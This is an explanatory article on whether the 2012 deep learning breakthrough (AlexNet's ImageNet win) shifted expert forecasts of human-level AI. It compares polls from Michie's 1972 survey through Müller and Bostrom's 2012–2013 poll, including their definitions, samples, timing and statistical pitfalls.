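# How the deep learning breakthrough shifted expert forecasts of human-level AI

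## What happened in 2012 and how forecasts of human-level AI are stated

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches people at most or all intellectual work. Researchers have no agreed test for it, and they have long disagreed about when, or whether, anyone will build it. Since the early 1970s, several groups have polled computer scientists for their estimates. These estimates matter for policy because a government would prepare differently for a technology expected in ten years than for one expected in a hundred.

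In October 2012 a program that used deep learning, a method most computer vision researchers had neglected, won the main contest in image recognition by a wide margin. Within two years nearly every entrant used the method, and it was later used to build the chatbots of the 2020s. Polls taken before and after 2012 do not by themselves show whether the breakthrough led AI researchers to forecast earlier dates for human-level AI, because the pollsters asked different people and defined human-level AI in different ways.

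### Deep learning in brief

Most software follows instructions that a programmer wrote in advance. *Popular information* (Davour, 2024), a lay account of that year's Nobel Prize in Physics, compares this to following a recipe. A neural network instead learns from examples. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awarded the prize, describes such networks as large collections of nodes joined by weighted connections. In a typical network, each node multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights of the connections, adds up the results and passes on a new number. A network for recognizing pictures takes in the color values of the pixels and produces a score for every possible label.

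Before training, the scores are useless. Training improves them by showing the network pictures that people have labeled. The standard algorithm, backpropagation, measures the difference between the network's output and the correct answer, then adjusts the weights slightly, working backward from the last layer to the first. After many adjustments, the network can label pictures that were not in its training set. During training, its layers also learn to respond to useful patterns, called features, such as edges and textures. Engineers had previously designed these features by hand. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, so that they learn their own features.

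Neural networks and backpropagation were decades old by 2012. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, a history from the Computer History Museum, traces simple neural networks to the late 1950s and the revival of backpropagation to 1986. For decades afterward, neural networks could not consistently beat rival methods. According to Hsu, they lacked very large sets of training data, which the web eventually supplied, and cheap computing power, which came from GPUs, chips that manufacturers had developed for 3D graphics.

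### The 2012 ImageNet result

The data came from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labeled photographs assembled by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University and her students. From 2010 her group ran a yearly contest on part of it. Entrants trained programs on about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, then used the programs to label new pictures. Each program could make five guesses per picture, because a picture officially labeled "strawberry" might also show an apple. The error rate was the share of pictures for which all five guesses were wrong.

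Progress before 2012 was slow. The winning error rate in 2010 was 28.2%, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that the best rate was 25.8% by the end of the 2011 contest and that nobody had yet entered a deep learning model. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered one under the team name SuperVision. The model, later known as AlexNet, had 60 million adjustable weights, and the team trained it for about a week on two GPUs.

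The official table from ImageNet (2012) gives AlexNet an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo. The winning entry used some extra training pictures. With only the supplied pictures, AlexNet's error rate was 16.4%, the figure many histories quote, which was still almost ten percentage points below the runner-up's. The abstract of the AlexNet paper also gives a rate of 18.9%, but that is for the 2010 test pictures. The runner-up did no better than the previous year's winner, so without AlexNet the contest would have shown no progress in 2012. In a later ImageNet analysis, AlexNet was ahead of the runner-up in nearly all categories, so its lead did not come from just a few easy ones.

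The news spread in stages, which matters when judging whether a poll came before or after it. ImageNet sent preliminary results to participants on October 8, held a workshop in Florence on October 12 and released the full results on October 13 (ImageNet, 2012). A wider public read about deep learning on November 23 in a front-page *New York Times* story, *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs* (Markoff, 2012). The story reported gains in speech recognition, drug discovery and the reading of traffic signs, but did not mention AlexNet. The AlexNet paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), is in the proceedings of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which met from December 3 to 8 (NeurIPS, *NIPS Meeting Dates 2012*). A computer vision specialist could therefore have known the result in mid-October, while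 a researcher elsewhere in AI might easily not have heard of it until December or later.

Hsu writes that veteran vision researchers at Florence remained unconvinced by the result, although Yann LeCun, a longtime neural network researcher, immediately called it a turning point. Even so, researchers soon changed their methods. Olga Russakovsky and the contest's other organizers reported in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) that the vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep networks. By 2015 the winning error rate was 3.57%, below a trained person's rate of roughly 5%.

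October 2012 is a convenient but somewhat artificial date for the breakthrough. Hinton's students had already succeeded in speech recognition, and in 2011 a Swiss laboratory's network won four smaller image contests. Some researchers were convinced that deep learning worked before AlexNet, and many others took another year after it.

### Dates, probabilities and horizons

A usable forecast of human-level AI needs a defined event, a probability and a year. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of experts between November 2012 and May 2013. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to name the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability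 of HLMI. This is a fixed-probability question, whereas a fixed-year question asks how likely HLMI is within a given period, such as 10, 25 or 50 years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers that used both forms and a more demanding definition of HLMI.

Asking for years at three probabilities shows how unsure a person is. Someone who answers 2035, 2040 and 2045 has the same 50% year as someone who answers 2025, 2040 and 2150, but is far more certain about the timing.

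Headlines usually report the median date, the year by which the middle respondent, or a survey's combined forecast, gives human-level AI a 50% chance. A few very late answers can distort the mean. Müller and Bostrom let people enter any year up to 5000, and such answers pulled the mean 50% year to 2081, while the median was 2040. A combined forecast also depends on the method used to produce it. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, and the average reached 50% after 45 years, in 2061. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a page on the same survey from the research group that helped run it, gives 2057 as the median answer to the fixed-probability question alone.

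The horizon is the number of years between the survey and the median date. Some pollsters ask for it directly: where Müller and Bostrom asked "by what year", the questionnaire from AI Impacts (2022) asked "how many years until". The conversion is simple subtraction, but the two measures can give opposite impressions of the same change. Suppose a group's median date in 2013 is 2050, a horizon of 37 years, and the group answers again in 2016:

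| Median date given in 2016 | Change in date | Horizon | Change in horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2047 | 3 years earlier | 31 years | 6 years shorter |
| 2050 | none | 34 years | 3 years shorter |
| 2052 | 2 years later | 36 years | 1 year shorter |
| 2053 | 3 years later | 37 years | none |
| 2056 | 6 years later | 40 years | 3 years longer |

The change in the horizon equals the change in the date minus the time between the surveys. If the date moves later by less than the time that has passed, the horizon shrinks. In the row for 2052, for example, the group expects human-level AI at a later date than before, but fewer years away. The size of a change in real surveys can be confusing for the same reason. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, described the forecast as about eight years shorter than in 2016. The horizon had fallen from 45 years to 37, but the date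 had moved only from 2061 to 2059.

The forecast date is usually a better guide than the horizon, the number of years until that date, to whether people changed their minds. If a group always answers "in 25 years or so", a habit Müller and Bostrom mention in past predictions, its horizon stays the same while its date gets a year later every year. Even the date needs some care, because time passing without HLMI is itself a little evidence. For example, an imaginary forecaster in 2012 gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. If 2022 passes without HLMI, 90 points of the original probability remain. The new median falls after half of those, at the original 55% mark, which is about 2044 if the forecaster spread the probability evenly between 2040 and 2075. The date has moved four years later and the horizon has shrunk from 28 years to 22, though the forecaster has learned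 only that HLMI did not arrive by 2022.

### Calibration

Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance should occur. Calibration applies to a set of forecasts, so human-level AI, as a single event, is a poor test of it. Until the event is resolved, a forecast of a 50% chance by 2050 can't be compared with an outcome. Even if human-level AI arrived in 2045, that would be consistent with forecasts of 20%, 50% or 80%. It would favor the 80% forecast over the 20% forecast by a factor of four, but it couldn't show that either forecaster was calibrated.

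If an early forecast date has passed without human-level AI, that doesn't settle whether the forecast was good either. An event given a 10% chance of happening by 2022 should fail to happen by then nine times in ten. Surveying more people doesn't help, because they are all forecasting the same event. Grace and colleagues had 352 respondents, but there would still be only one outcome to check their forecasts against.

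Calibration can be tested with a larger number of events that have earlier dates. Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 milestones, narrow tasks such as writing a high-school essay, and pointed out that many had dates within a decade and so would provide evidence of the experts' reliability. If all 32 median dates had passed, a calibrated group would expect about 16 of the milestones to have arrived on time. If the milestones were independent, chance alone would keep the count between 11 and 21 about 95% of the time. But one advance in language models can achieve several language milestones at once, so the 32 milestones carry less information than 32 unrelated events. Good calibration on essays and translation would also leave open how well the same people can forecast a machine that does every job.

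### Three questions to keep apart

Claims that deep learning "changed the timelines" often combine three separate questions: whether forecasts changed, whether deep learning caused the change, and whether they changed by the right amount.

To measure whether forecasts moved, pollsters need to ask the same question of the same people, or at least similar people, before and after 2012. If enthusiasts answer the first poll and ordinary researchers answer the second, the median date can shift by decades even if nobody has changed their mind. A stricter definition of human-level AI can have the same effect. These differences can also hide a real change, such as when researchers bring their dates forward but the later poll uses a stricter definition.

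Judging whether deep learning caused a change in forecasts requires estimating what the same researchers would have predicted without it. Computing power and corporate spending on AI also grew over these years, and public debate about advanced AI may have influenced answers too. The timing of polls helps somewhat, since AlexNet could not have affected a poll that closed before October 2012, but a later change could still have other causes.

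In 2013, reasonable people could disagree about how much the new evidence should change forecasts of human-level AI. The case for a large revision was that one method had suddenly done well at several unrelated tasks and seemed likely to improve with more computing power. Hinton told Markoff that "it scales beautifully" and that one need only make it bigger and faster. If he was right, much of the remaining progress toward human-level AI depended on hardware and data. But sorting photographs into a thousand categories is far from doing most human jobs, and Markoff reminded his readers that some computer scientists in the 1960s had thought a workable AI was ten years off. Researchers who already expected neural networks to succeed also had less reason to revise their forecasts than those who had written them off, so an unchanged forecast could reflect either stubbornness or consistency. Later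 events are relevant but can't settle the question alone, because a forecaster can weigh the evidence of 2013 correctly and still be wrong about 2026.

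## Establishing what researchers expected before 2012

There is little record of what researchers expected before the 2012 breakthrough. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) reports knowing of only one expert poll on human-level AI before 2005, conducted in 1972. Researchers and enthusiasts ran several more between 2005 and 2012. Most were small and informal, and the definition of human-level AI varied between polls.

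### Michie's 1972 poll

Donald Michie, who directed machine intelligence research at the University of Edinburgh, reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). Respondents estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system with "intelligence at adult human level". AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* left open whether Michie had run the poll himself, but archival work by Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, shows that the questionnaire was his own and that he had also used it at a small conference on Lake Como in June 1972.

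Michie published the answers only as a graph. Müller and Bostrom report five values from it as percentages: 0% for 5 years, 1% for 10 years, 17% for 20 years, 19% for 50 years and 25% for more than 50 years. These add up to only 62%, which would leave out more than a third of the respondents. The values make better sense as numbers of people. On that reading, 62 of the 67 answered the question, close to the 63 respondents that Grace (2015) mentions in *Michie and overoptimism*. Eighteen of them (29%) expected human-level AI within 20 years, 19 (31%) chose 50 years and 25 (40%) chose more than 50.

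A second source supports this reading. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) includes a table of what appears to be the same poll, from which Muehlhauser takes shares of 27%, 32% and 42%. The two sets of figures differ by about one person in each group.

When the values are correctly read as counts, 37 of the 62 respondents, or 60%, expected human-level AI within 50 years, so the middle respondent chose 50 years and the median date is 2022. If the values were percentages, only 37% would have expected it by then, and the median date would be later. The 2022 date is approximate because the form seems to have offered nothing between 20 and 50 years, and as Grace points out, someone who thought 35 years likely may have rounded up. Michie also didn't ask for probabilities, so an answer of "50 years" need not mean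 a 50% chance by then.

### The polls of 2005 to 2012

The fullest list of the later polls is AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015). It begins with a 2005 poll by William Bainbridge of 26 contributors to reports on "converging technologies", such as nanotechnology and cognitive science. Among other things, Bainbridge asked when people would have the computing power and knowledge to build machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain". The median answer was 2085. Few of the 26 worked in AI, so the poll is weak evidence of what AI researchers thought.

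The best evidence on a broader academic audience comes from AI@50, a conference held in 2006, fifty years after the Dartmouth workshop that gave the field its name. The audience included many prominent AI researchers, all the living participants of the 1956 workshop, graduate students and a few theoreticians. They answered multiple-choice questions on wireless devices. The organizers never published the results but gave them to Müller and Bostrom, who printed a selection. One question asked for the earliest date at which machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who answered, 23 (19%) chose a period within the next 50 years, 50 (41%) chose more than 50 years and 50 (41%) chose "never".

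This result is very pessimistic, probably in part because of the wording. "Every other aspect" is a strict standard, and someone could answer "never" because they doubted that machines would simulate humor or emotion, while still expecting them to do most jobs. Another question asked when scientists would understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Only 15 of 110 people answered "never", and 51 (46%) expected it within 50 years. Assuming the same 123 people were polled on both questions, at most 28 would have answered "never" to this one, even counting all 13 who skipped it. At least 22 of the 50 who had ruled out full simulation of human intelligence therefore thought that scientists would eventually know enough about the brain to simulate human thought. This suggests that many of the "never" votes were not firm rejections of human-level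 AI, although understanding the brain is not the same as building the machine.

In August 2007 Bruce Klein, who was then with the AI company Novamente and the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, asked when AI would surpass human-level intelligence. He collected 888 answers, more than twice as many as all the other polls discussed here combined, with a median somewhere between 2030 and 2050. AI Impacts could establish only that the respondents were acquaintances of Klein, who was enthusiastic about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The large sample is therefore of little help, because more answers from the same circle can't correct for its optimism.

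The first of these polls to ask for dates at several probabilities took place at AGI-09, a 2009 conference for people working directly on AGI. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports answers from 21 attendees. Their median estimates for when AI would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse so well that judges take it for a person, were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The median years for a 50% chance were 2030 for passing a third-grade exam and 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. Respondents disagreed strongly about when AI would reach these milestones and even about their order.

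AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that 17 of the 21 respondents were actively engaged in AI research. Six were doctoral students and one was a patent attorney. The sample was so small that, even if it had been drawn at random from AGI researchers, the median for all such researchers could plausibly have been anywhere between the sixth-earliest and the sixth-latest answer. The pollsters also asked how $100 billion in funding for AGI research would change the dates (some forms said $1 billion because of a typing error). Respondents changed their dates by only a few years, so they apparently did not see money as the main obstacle.

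In January 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford, polled participants at its own conference on machine intelligence. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 responses, a rate of about 41%. It defines human-level AI as a machine that could replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median estimates were 2028 for a 10% chance of human-level AI, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2150 for a 90% chance. For the 50% year, the middle half of the answers ran from 2040 to 2080, and the latest was 3050. Two respondents implied that human-level AI was impossible.

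Sandberg and Bostrom called this an informal poll of a self-selected group and advised readers to take it "with a large grain of salt". Some attendees had come in groups that presumably shared similar views, so the 35 responses were not independent. Most people also rounded their answers to a decade, so a ten-year difference between two medians can come from rounding alone.

*Timeline of AI timelines*, an online chronology, lists another poll, which James Barrat and Ben Goertzel conducted among 60 people at the AGI-11 conference in August 2011. Nearly half expected AGI before 2030, and almost 90% expected it before 2100. The median forecast was therefore 2030 or later, though probably not much later.

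In 2011 and 2012 Alexander Kruel, a transhumanist writer, put roughly the same questions to a series of scientists and other thinkers, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the early AI researcher Nils Nilsson and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. AI Impacts counts 37 respondents, about half of whom worked on AGI, and gives median years of 2025, 2035 and 2070. Kruel's criterion was easier to meet than most. He asked about AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, which could exist well before AI that could also nurse patients or repair plumbing. He also told respondents to assume favorable political and economic conditions.

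| Poll | Who answered | Event | Median date | Horizon in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 computer scientists polled, about 62 answering | Intelligence at adult human level | 2022 | 50 |
| Bainbridge, 2005 | 26 technology experts, few in AI | Machines equivalent to the human brain | 2085 | 80 |
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 people at an academic AI conference | Simulation of every aspect of human intelligence | After 2056 | More than 50 |
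| Klein, 2007 | 888 people, mostly AI optimists | AI surpasses human-level intelligence | 2030–2050 | 23–43 |
| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | 21 people at an AGI conference | Passing the Turing test | 2040 | 31 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, January 2011 | 35 people at a machine intelligence conference | Replacing people in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2050 | 39 |
| AGI-11, August 2011 | 60 people at an AGI conference | AGI | 2030 or later | 19 or more |
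| Kruel, 2011–2012 | 37 interviewees, about half in AGI | Human-level science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2035 | 23–24 |

### The large share of AGI researchers

The last five polls in the table have earlier median dates than the two before them, and all five drew heavily on people who worked on AGI or took a strong interest in it. Müller and Bostrom describe those who pursued general AI directly as a small minority of the field, while most researchers worked on specific scientific and engineering problems. The minority held conferences on general AI, where it was convenient to survey them.

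AI Impacts gives two reasons to expect AGI researchers to predict early dates. People who think human-level AI is achievable soon are more likely to choose it as a career, so AGI researchers start out more optimistic than their colleagues. People also tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. The field's appeal to optimists explains why its researchers gave early dates, but it doesn't prove those dates wrong. AGI researchers had also thought about the question more than most, while someone who spends a career on machine translation may have no considered view of when a machine could do every job.

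These polls also don't show how large the effect was. AI@50 and AGI-09 were only three years apart, and their median dates differ by at least 16 years. Some of that gap must come from the definitions, because the AI@50 question covered every aspect of human intelligence and the AGI-09 question required only a convincing conversation. Müller and Bostrom asked both kinds of researcher the same question, but they didn't start until November 2012.

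Interest in the subject may have mattered more than profession. The people at the 2011 Oxford conference came from philosophy, computer science, robotics and business, and Sandberg and Bostrom found that their views did not depend strongly on their formal background. But with 35 people in four groups, only a very large difference would have shown up, and Sandberg and Bostrom report comparisons for some answers but not for dates.

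### Hanson's question about past progress

Starting in 2012, the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts he met socially how far their own subfield had moved toward human-level ability in the previous 20 years. He did not ask them to predict dates. Excluding subfields that had already reached that level, nearly all of the roughly ten experts said theirs had covered 10% or less of the distance. Six also commented on whether progress was speeding up. Only one thought it was, and that person worked in the slowest-moving subfield, according to AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014).

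At the same rate of progress, a subfield that covered 10% of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years would need another 180 years to cover the rest. A subfield that covered 5% would need another 380. Hanson drew the more cautious conclusion that human-level AI was at least a century away, which is still more than twice the time forecast in any of the AGI-heavy polls.

There is a good argument for asking experts about past progress in their own field. An expert in speech recognition has seen 20 years of progress there, but has no comparable experience of the future of AI in general. Asking about the past also leaves less room for wishful thinking about one's own projects. However, experts may find it hard to express this progress as a percentage of the way to human level, because nobody knows how much work remains. Ten casual conversations are also a very small sample, and since Hanson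 began in 2012, some of the answers he collected may date from after AlexNet.

The greatest weakness is the assumption of a constant pace. Suppose a subfield has covered 10% of the distance to human level in the past 20 years, but its speed doubles every 20 years from then on. It will cover another 20% in the next 20 years and 40% in the 20 years after that, and will reach human level after about 49 years instead of 180. A method that sped up many subfields at once would therefore invalidate the forecast. The 2016 survey included similar questions, and AI Impacts did not find equally long timelines when it first looked at the answers, although nobody had yet analyzed them carefully.

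### Is human-level AI always a few decades away?

Besides conducting polls, researchers have collected predictions that individuals made in books, articles and interviews. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analyzed a database, assembled by two researchers at the Singularity Institute, of 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s. Ninety-five gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of these to a single year and tested two popular beliefs. They found no evidence that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away, which supported the belief that it is always that far off. The experts' predictions also contradicted one another and looked much like earlier predictions that had already failed.

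I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Michie as a codebreaker, is one early forecaster who fits the pattern well. Muehlhauser collected his predictions. In 1959 Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take about 20 years. In 1962 he predicted that machines would bring about an explosive development in science by 1978, 16 years away. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person around 1994, give or take ten years. The predicted events differ, but over those eleven years his date moved about 15 years later, and each date was 16 to 24 years away when he gave it.

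But published predictions are a poor guide to what researchers in general believed. Muehlhauser sorted 65 forecasts from a later version of the collection and found that about 70% came from three sources: five from the first AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from Kruel's interviews. Only three were made between 1971 and 1992. The collection's compilers had ties to the same futurist circles, and Muehlhauser suspects that compilers from machine learning would have found a rather different set of forecasts.

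People who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to publish a date than people who think it too remote to discuss, and most early AI papers gave no forecast. Some well-known examples of early optimism are also weaker than they look. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had written in 1963 that the problem of machines becoming smarter than people and taking over was a long way off, if it ever arose.

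The polls avoid part of this problem because they include people who would never have published a prediction. They do not support the strong form of the claim. Of the eight polls in the table, only Kruel's has a horizon clearly between 15 and 25 years, although the AGI-11 poll may have had one too and Klein's range begins at 23. If early researchers always expected AI in 20 years, Michie's respondents should have been especially optimistic, but their median was 50 years. Grace notes that this poll alone contains more forecasts than the collection of individual predictions has from before 2005.

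The weaker claim that the date is always a few decades away fits the AGI-heavy polls, whose horizons ran from about 19 to 43 years. But those polls all took place between 2007 and 2012, too short a period to show whether the date keeps receding. The closest available test is to compare the broader academic polls from 1972 and 2006. The median date moved from 2022 to some time after 2056, so the horizon grew from 50 years to more than 50.

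Part of that change could come from AI@50's stricter question and its "never" option, which is not among the answers to Michie's question about dates. Still, if academic researchers had a usual answer before 2012, it was closer to "in 50 years or more" than to "in 25 years or so".

### A baseline for 2012

For AGI researchers and others close to them, a median date between 2035 and 2050 is a reasonable baseline. They were very uncertain. In the three polls that asked for probabilities, the median year was between 2020 and 2028 for a 10% chance and between 2070 and 2150 for a 90% chance. Given the small samples and the rounding, a later poll of similar people would have to differ by well over ten years to mean much.

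The baseline for a mixed academic audience is that human-level AI would take more than 50 years or never arrive, as 81% said at AI@50. This baseline is less secure than the percentage suggests because it rests mainly on one vote that used a strict definition. Bainbridge's median forecast of 2085 and the slow progress described by Hanson's experts also support it, but Bainbridge's group included few AI researchers and Hanson's had only about ten members.

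No pollster before 2012 set out to sample machine learning researchers, the people closest to the breakthrough, so there is no direct baseline for them. Whether they seem to have become more optimistic or more pessimistic can depend on which earlier poll is used instead. For example, if a later poll of machine learning researchers gave a median date of 2060, they would seem more pessimistic than those polled at the AGI conferences. They might still seem more optimistic than those polled at AI@50, many of whom had ruled out human-level AI altogether.

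## Dating the 2012–2013 polls against the breakthrough

Müller and Bostrom sent invitations to their poll of AI experts between November 2012, a month after the ImageNet result, and May 2013. Summaries of the poll usually quote its combined median date for HLMI, 2040. Whether that date is a good baseline for later surveys depends on who answered and how much they knew about deep learning at the time.

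### What Müller and Bostrom asked

Müller and Bostrom coined "HLMI" because existing terms, such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", would have associated the questionnaire with a particular camp.

In hindsight, Müller and Bostrom thought they should have explained what their definition meant by "most" human professions. A machine that could drive, cook, clean and serve customers might do the jobs of a large share of workers but master only a few of the professions in a careers directory. Muehlhauser suggested a tighter definition, under which a machine could do 95% of the occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics as well as the median worker, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. Müller and Bostrom's definition set no percentage or cost limit, so two people who expected the same machines could have given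 different dates.

Müller and Bostrom first asked respondents to tick the research approaches that might contribute most to HLMI, so that people would think about what HLMI requires before estimating when it would arrive. For each of the three probabilities, respondents then chose a year or ticked "never".

The online form is dated September 2012. The ImageNet contest accepted entries until September 30, so Müller and Bostrom had probably settled their wording before the contest's organizers knew how well AlexNet would do.

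### The four groups

| Group | Invited in | Answers | Response rate | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | November 2012 | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI | December 2012 | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| EETN | April 2013 | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| TOP100 | May 2013 | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Combined | | 170 of about 549 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

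The PT-AI group had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki in October 2011, more than a year before the poll. Most were theorists who did no technical work, and many distrusted claims that progress in AI would be easy. The AGI group came from two linked conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford, and the vast majority did technical work. EETN is the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers. TOP100 consisted of the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft's academic search engine. They were older than the average academic, and many worked in the United States.

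Across the four groups, 107 of the 170 answers came from computer scientists and 20 from philosophers. Müller and Bostrom sent a single questionnaire to the few people who belonged to more than one group and counted each person's answer once per group, so there were probably slightly fewer than 170 respondents.

### How the AGI group moved the combined median

AGI conference participants were 20% of the people invited but gave 42% of the answers. They had just attended a meeting that Müller and Bostrom hosted, where they heard the poll announced. Most of the Greek researchers and the most-cited researchers had probably never heard of Müller or Bostrom.

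Including the AGI group lowered the combined median to 2040, which was that group's own median. The other three groups had medians of 2048, 2050 and 2050, so the median for those three together must fall between 2048 and 2050. The two medians of 2050 came from EETN and TOP100, the groups of mainstream technical researchers.

The size of the gap is uncertain because, if many people answered with a round 2040 or 2050, a few different answers could move a median by a decade. But published predictions show a gap in the same direction. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorts public predictions made since 2000 by type of predictor, and gives median dates of 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers.

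The groups gave similar dates for a 10% chance of HLMI, all between 2020 and 2024, with the Greek researchers earliest. Their dates for a 90% chance ranged from 2065 to 2093, with the AGI group earliest. AGI researchers therefore stood out more for their confidence that HLMI would come within about fifty years than for thinking it might come very soon.

Müller and Bostrom asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI. The median answer was 90% in the AGI group and 50% in TOP100. On average, the AGI group gave a 24% chance that HLMI's long-run impact on humanity would be "extremely bad", compared with 8% in TOP100.

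All the medians exclude people who ticked "never". Only seven did so for the 50% date, too few to matter much, but 28 did for the 90% date. If the other 142 all named a year, counting the 28 as later than any year would put the median about 60% of the way through the named years, ranked from earliest to latest, instead of halfway. The combined 90% date of 2075 is therefore somewhat too early to represent all the respondents.

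### A discrepancy in the figures for TOP100

Some sources give a different median for the most-cited researchers. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives TOP100 dates of 2022, 2040 and 2075 instead of 2024, 2050 and 2070, as does AI Impacts' widely used list of surveys, last updated in January 2024. The discrepancy goes back at least to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion guide from September 2014.

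The dates in Müller and Bostrom's paper are almost certainly correct. The paper gives them in two tables, and Muehlhauser reports the same dates. The alternative dates are the same as those for all four groups combined, so someone probably copied the wrong row.

The error makes the most-cited researchers seem to agree with the AGI group. It also makes mainstream opinion in 2013 look ten years more optimistic than it was, which would distort any comparison with a later survey.

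Muehlhauser considers TOP100 the most useful of the early polls. It was the only one whose respondents were mostly AI scientists, not mainly HLMI enthusiasts, and chosen by an objective criterion. But that criterion, a Microsoft ranking that counted citations from all years, favored researchers with long careers. Many of them had become known for methods that deep learning was about to displace. The respondents are therefore a reasonable sample of the field's established leaders, but a poor sample of the younger people taking up deep learning.

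### The people who did not answer

More than two-thirds of the people invited did not respond. If those who thought HLMI impossible or the question silly were more likely to ignore the invitation, the medians are too early.

At least one person refused for that reason. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticized AI research for decades, had given a keynote at the Thessaloniki conference. He told Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire" and that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. They may have put off others like him by mentioning in the invitation that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence, although they also urged people to answer even if they thought the exercise futile.

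To find out what the majority who had not responded believed, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and urged them by personal email to respond. They left out the AGI group because they already considered it biased toward early dates, and the Greek group because they had contacted it through a mailing list and could not tell who had answered. Only three of the 28 responded.

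The two from TOP100 were extremely optimistic. Their 50% dates averaged about 2025, which was 25 years before their group's median. The one from PT-AI gave either 2083 or 2103. The year is unclear because the paper compares the answer with both the group's mean and its median, and the two comparisons imply different years. Müller and Bostrom correctly concluded that they had found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates, but three answers could hardly have provided such support, and the 25 people who still refused may have been the most skeptical.

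Skeptics who did not respond could have made the PT-AI group's median much later. Forty-five members of the group did not respond, although some of them had come to Thessaloniki only for a workshop on philosophy and the web. If 22 of the 45 had been sure that HLMI would never arrive, counting them would have moved the median from the 22nd-earliest of the 43 answers to roughly the 33rd, which is probably well after 2048.

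The small number of "never" answers also suggests that skeptics may have been underrepresented. Only 4% of respondents chose "never" for the 50% date, against 41% for the stricter question at AI@50 in 2006. The wording explains some of the difference, but skeptics could also ignore Müller and Bostrom's emailed survey more easily than a poll taken in the room at AI@50.

### Before, during or after the breakthrough?

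| Date | Deep learning | Müller and Bostrom's polls |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | ImageNet entries close on September 30 | Date on the questionnaire |
| October 2012 | ImageNet releases its results; Hinton's students win a drug-discovery contest | |
| November 2012 | *The New York Times* runs a front-page story on November 23 | PT-AI |
| December 2012 | Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's paper appears at NIPS, December 3–8 | AGI, about ten days after the Oxford conferences |
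| April 2013 | *MIT Technology Review* names deep learning a breakthrough technology | EETN |
| May 2013 | | TOP100 |

All four polls came after the ImageNet result, but the result could change a forecast only if the forecaster had heard of it and thought it relevant. The groups polled differed greatly in both respects.

The PT-AI answers are best treated as predating the breakthrough. Most of the group were not technical researchers, and in November the AlexNet paper had not yet appeared in the NIPS proceedings. Some may have read about deep learning in the *Times* before answering, particularly if they waited for one of the two reminders that Müller and Bostrom sent at ten-day intervals. But Markoff's story did not mention AlexNet, and a philosopher with firm doubts about AI had little reason to change a forecast within days of reading it.

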